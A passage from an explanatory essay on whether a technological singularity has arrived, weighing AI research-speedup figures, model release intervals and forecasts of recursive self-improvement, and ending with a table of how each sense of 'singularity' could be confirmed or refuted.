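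AI models have also outperformed people on some tasks. Shivam reports that in one test, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview made a program for training AI run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled human made it run about four times as fast. In another experiment, a team of Claude agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap on a safety problem, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic concluded that its models still had much poorer judgement than people about which goals to choose, and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

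AI can do a large share of the work without making research much faster. Anthropic has also reported that it found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress, which is consistent with Claude's 26 percent. If that figure were a share of research time and Claude's part took no time, the rest would still take 74 percent of the original time, so research would be only 35 percent faster. To double the speed, AI would have to cut the total time in half.

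The shrinking intervals between new models are weak evidence of a runaway. According to Forbes data that Shivam cites, Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next frontier model, then 73. Each interval was about 40 percent as long as the one before. If that pattern had continued, the next interval would have lasted 29 days, and infinitely many models would have appeared within seven weeks. But the average interval in 2026 was about 60 days. The intervals also aren't generation times in Ord's sense, because a company decides when to release a model and what to call it, and the previous model didn't necessarily build the new one.

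Clark has proposed a better test. In May he gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to train a more powerful successor with no human involved, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). He put the chance at 30 percent by the end of 2027. Outsiders could check whether a system had done this if the company let them watch. When Clark announced the singularity five months later, he did not claim that any system had.

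Even that event would complete only one round. To show an explosion, the successor would have to build its own successor, and the gains would have to stay large without the rounds getting longer. Researchers would also have to account for spending, because a company that buys twice as many chips every year may improve its models faster even if AI contributes nothing to the research. The fairest measure would be how quickly the software improves on a fixed stock of chips as AI takes over more of the research.

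### Where observation runs out

A prediction horizon is hard to test because the results arrive late. Testing whether people in 2026 could predict five years ahead means recording their forecasts and waiting until 2031. One-year forecasts give a quicker answer. If experts said they were 90 percent sure of each forecast and nine in ten came true, they could still predict a year ahead. If only half came true, and earlier experts had done much better at one-year forecasts, foresight would be getting worse. This would support the reply that a receding horizon can still come closer.

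No one can ever confirm the strict claim that what happened was unforeseeable, because even if every forecast was wrong, better forecasters might have succeeded. A single detailed forecast that came true could refute the claim, provided it wasn't a lucky guess.

No observation could confirm a finite-time singularity, because every measurement of population or output is a finite number. The claim can still be refuted, as von Foerster's formula was when its date for infinite population, 13 November 2026, passed with a finite number of people in the world.

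If the singularity means accelerating change, observers can establish that several fields are advancing faster than before, but not the day it began, because a smoothly accelerating curve has no distinct starting point. The Stripe founders chose 1 January as the date, and no evidence could show that 1 March would have been wrong unless they had first specified how large a change they were looking for.

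| Sense | What would confirm it | What would count against it | How things stood in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction horizon | Forecasts fail at ever shorter range; the strict claim that nobody could foresee events can't be confirmed | Detailed forecasts come true even after machines surpass people | Undecided, for lack of comparable records from different periods |
| Accelerating change | Many fields speed up for years, each in its own unit, and economic growth rises far above past rates | The gains stay in a few fields or fade after one jump | Rapid change in software and mathematics, little in the economy as a whole; no observation can fix a starting date |
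| Intelligence explosion | AI builds a better successor without human researchers, and later rounds bring large gains without taking longer | AI does more of the research, but gains shrink or rounds lengthen | AI does a growing share, by companies' own figures, but people still direct the work |
| Finite-time singularity | Nothing, because every measurement is finite | The quantity is still finite on the predicted date | The population formula has failed; Roodman's median date for world output, 2047, is still ahead |
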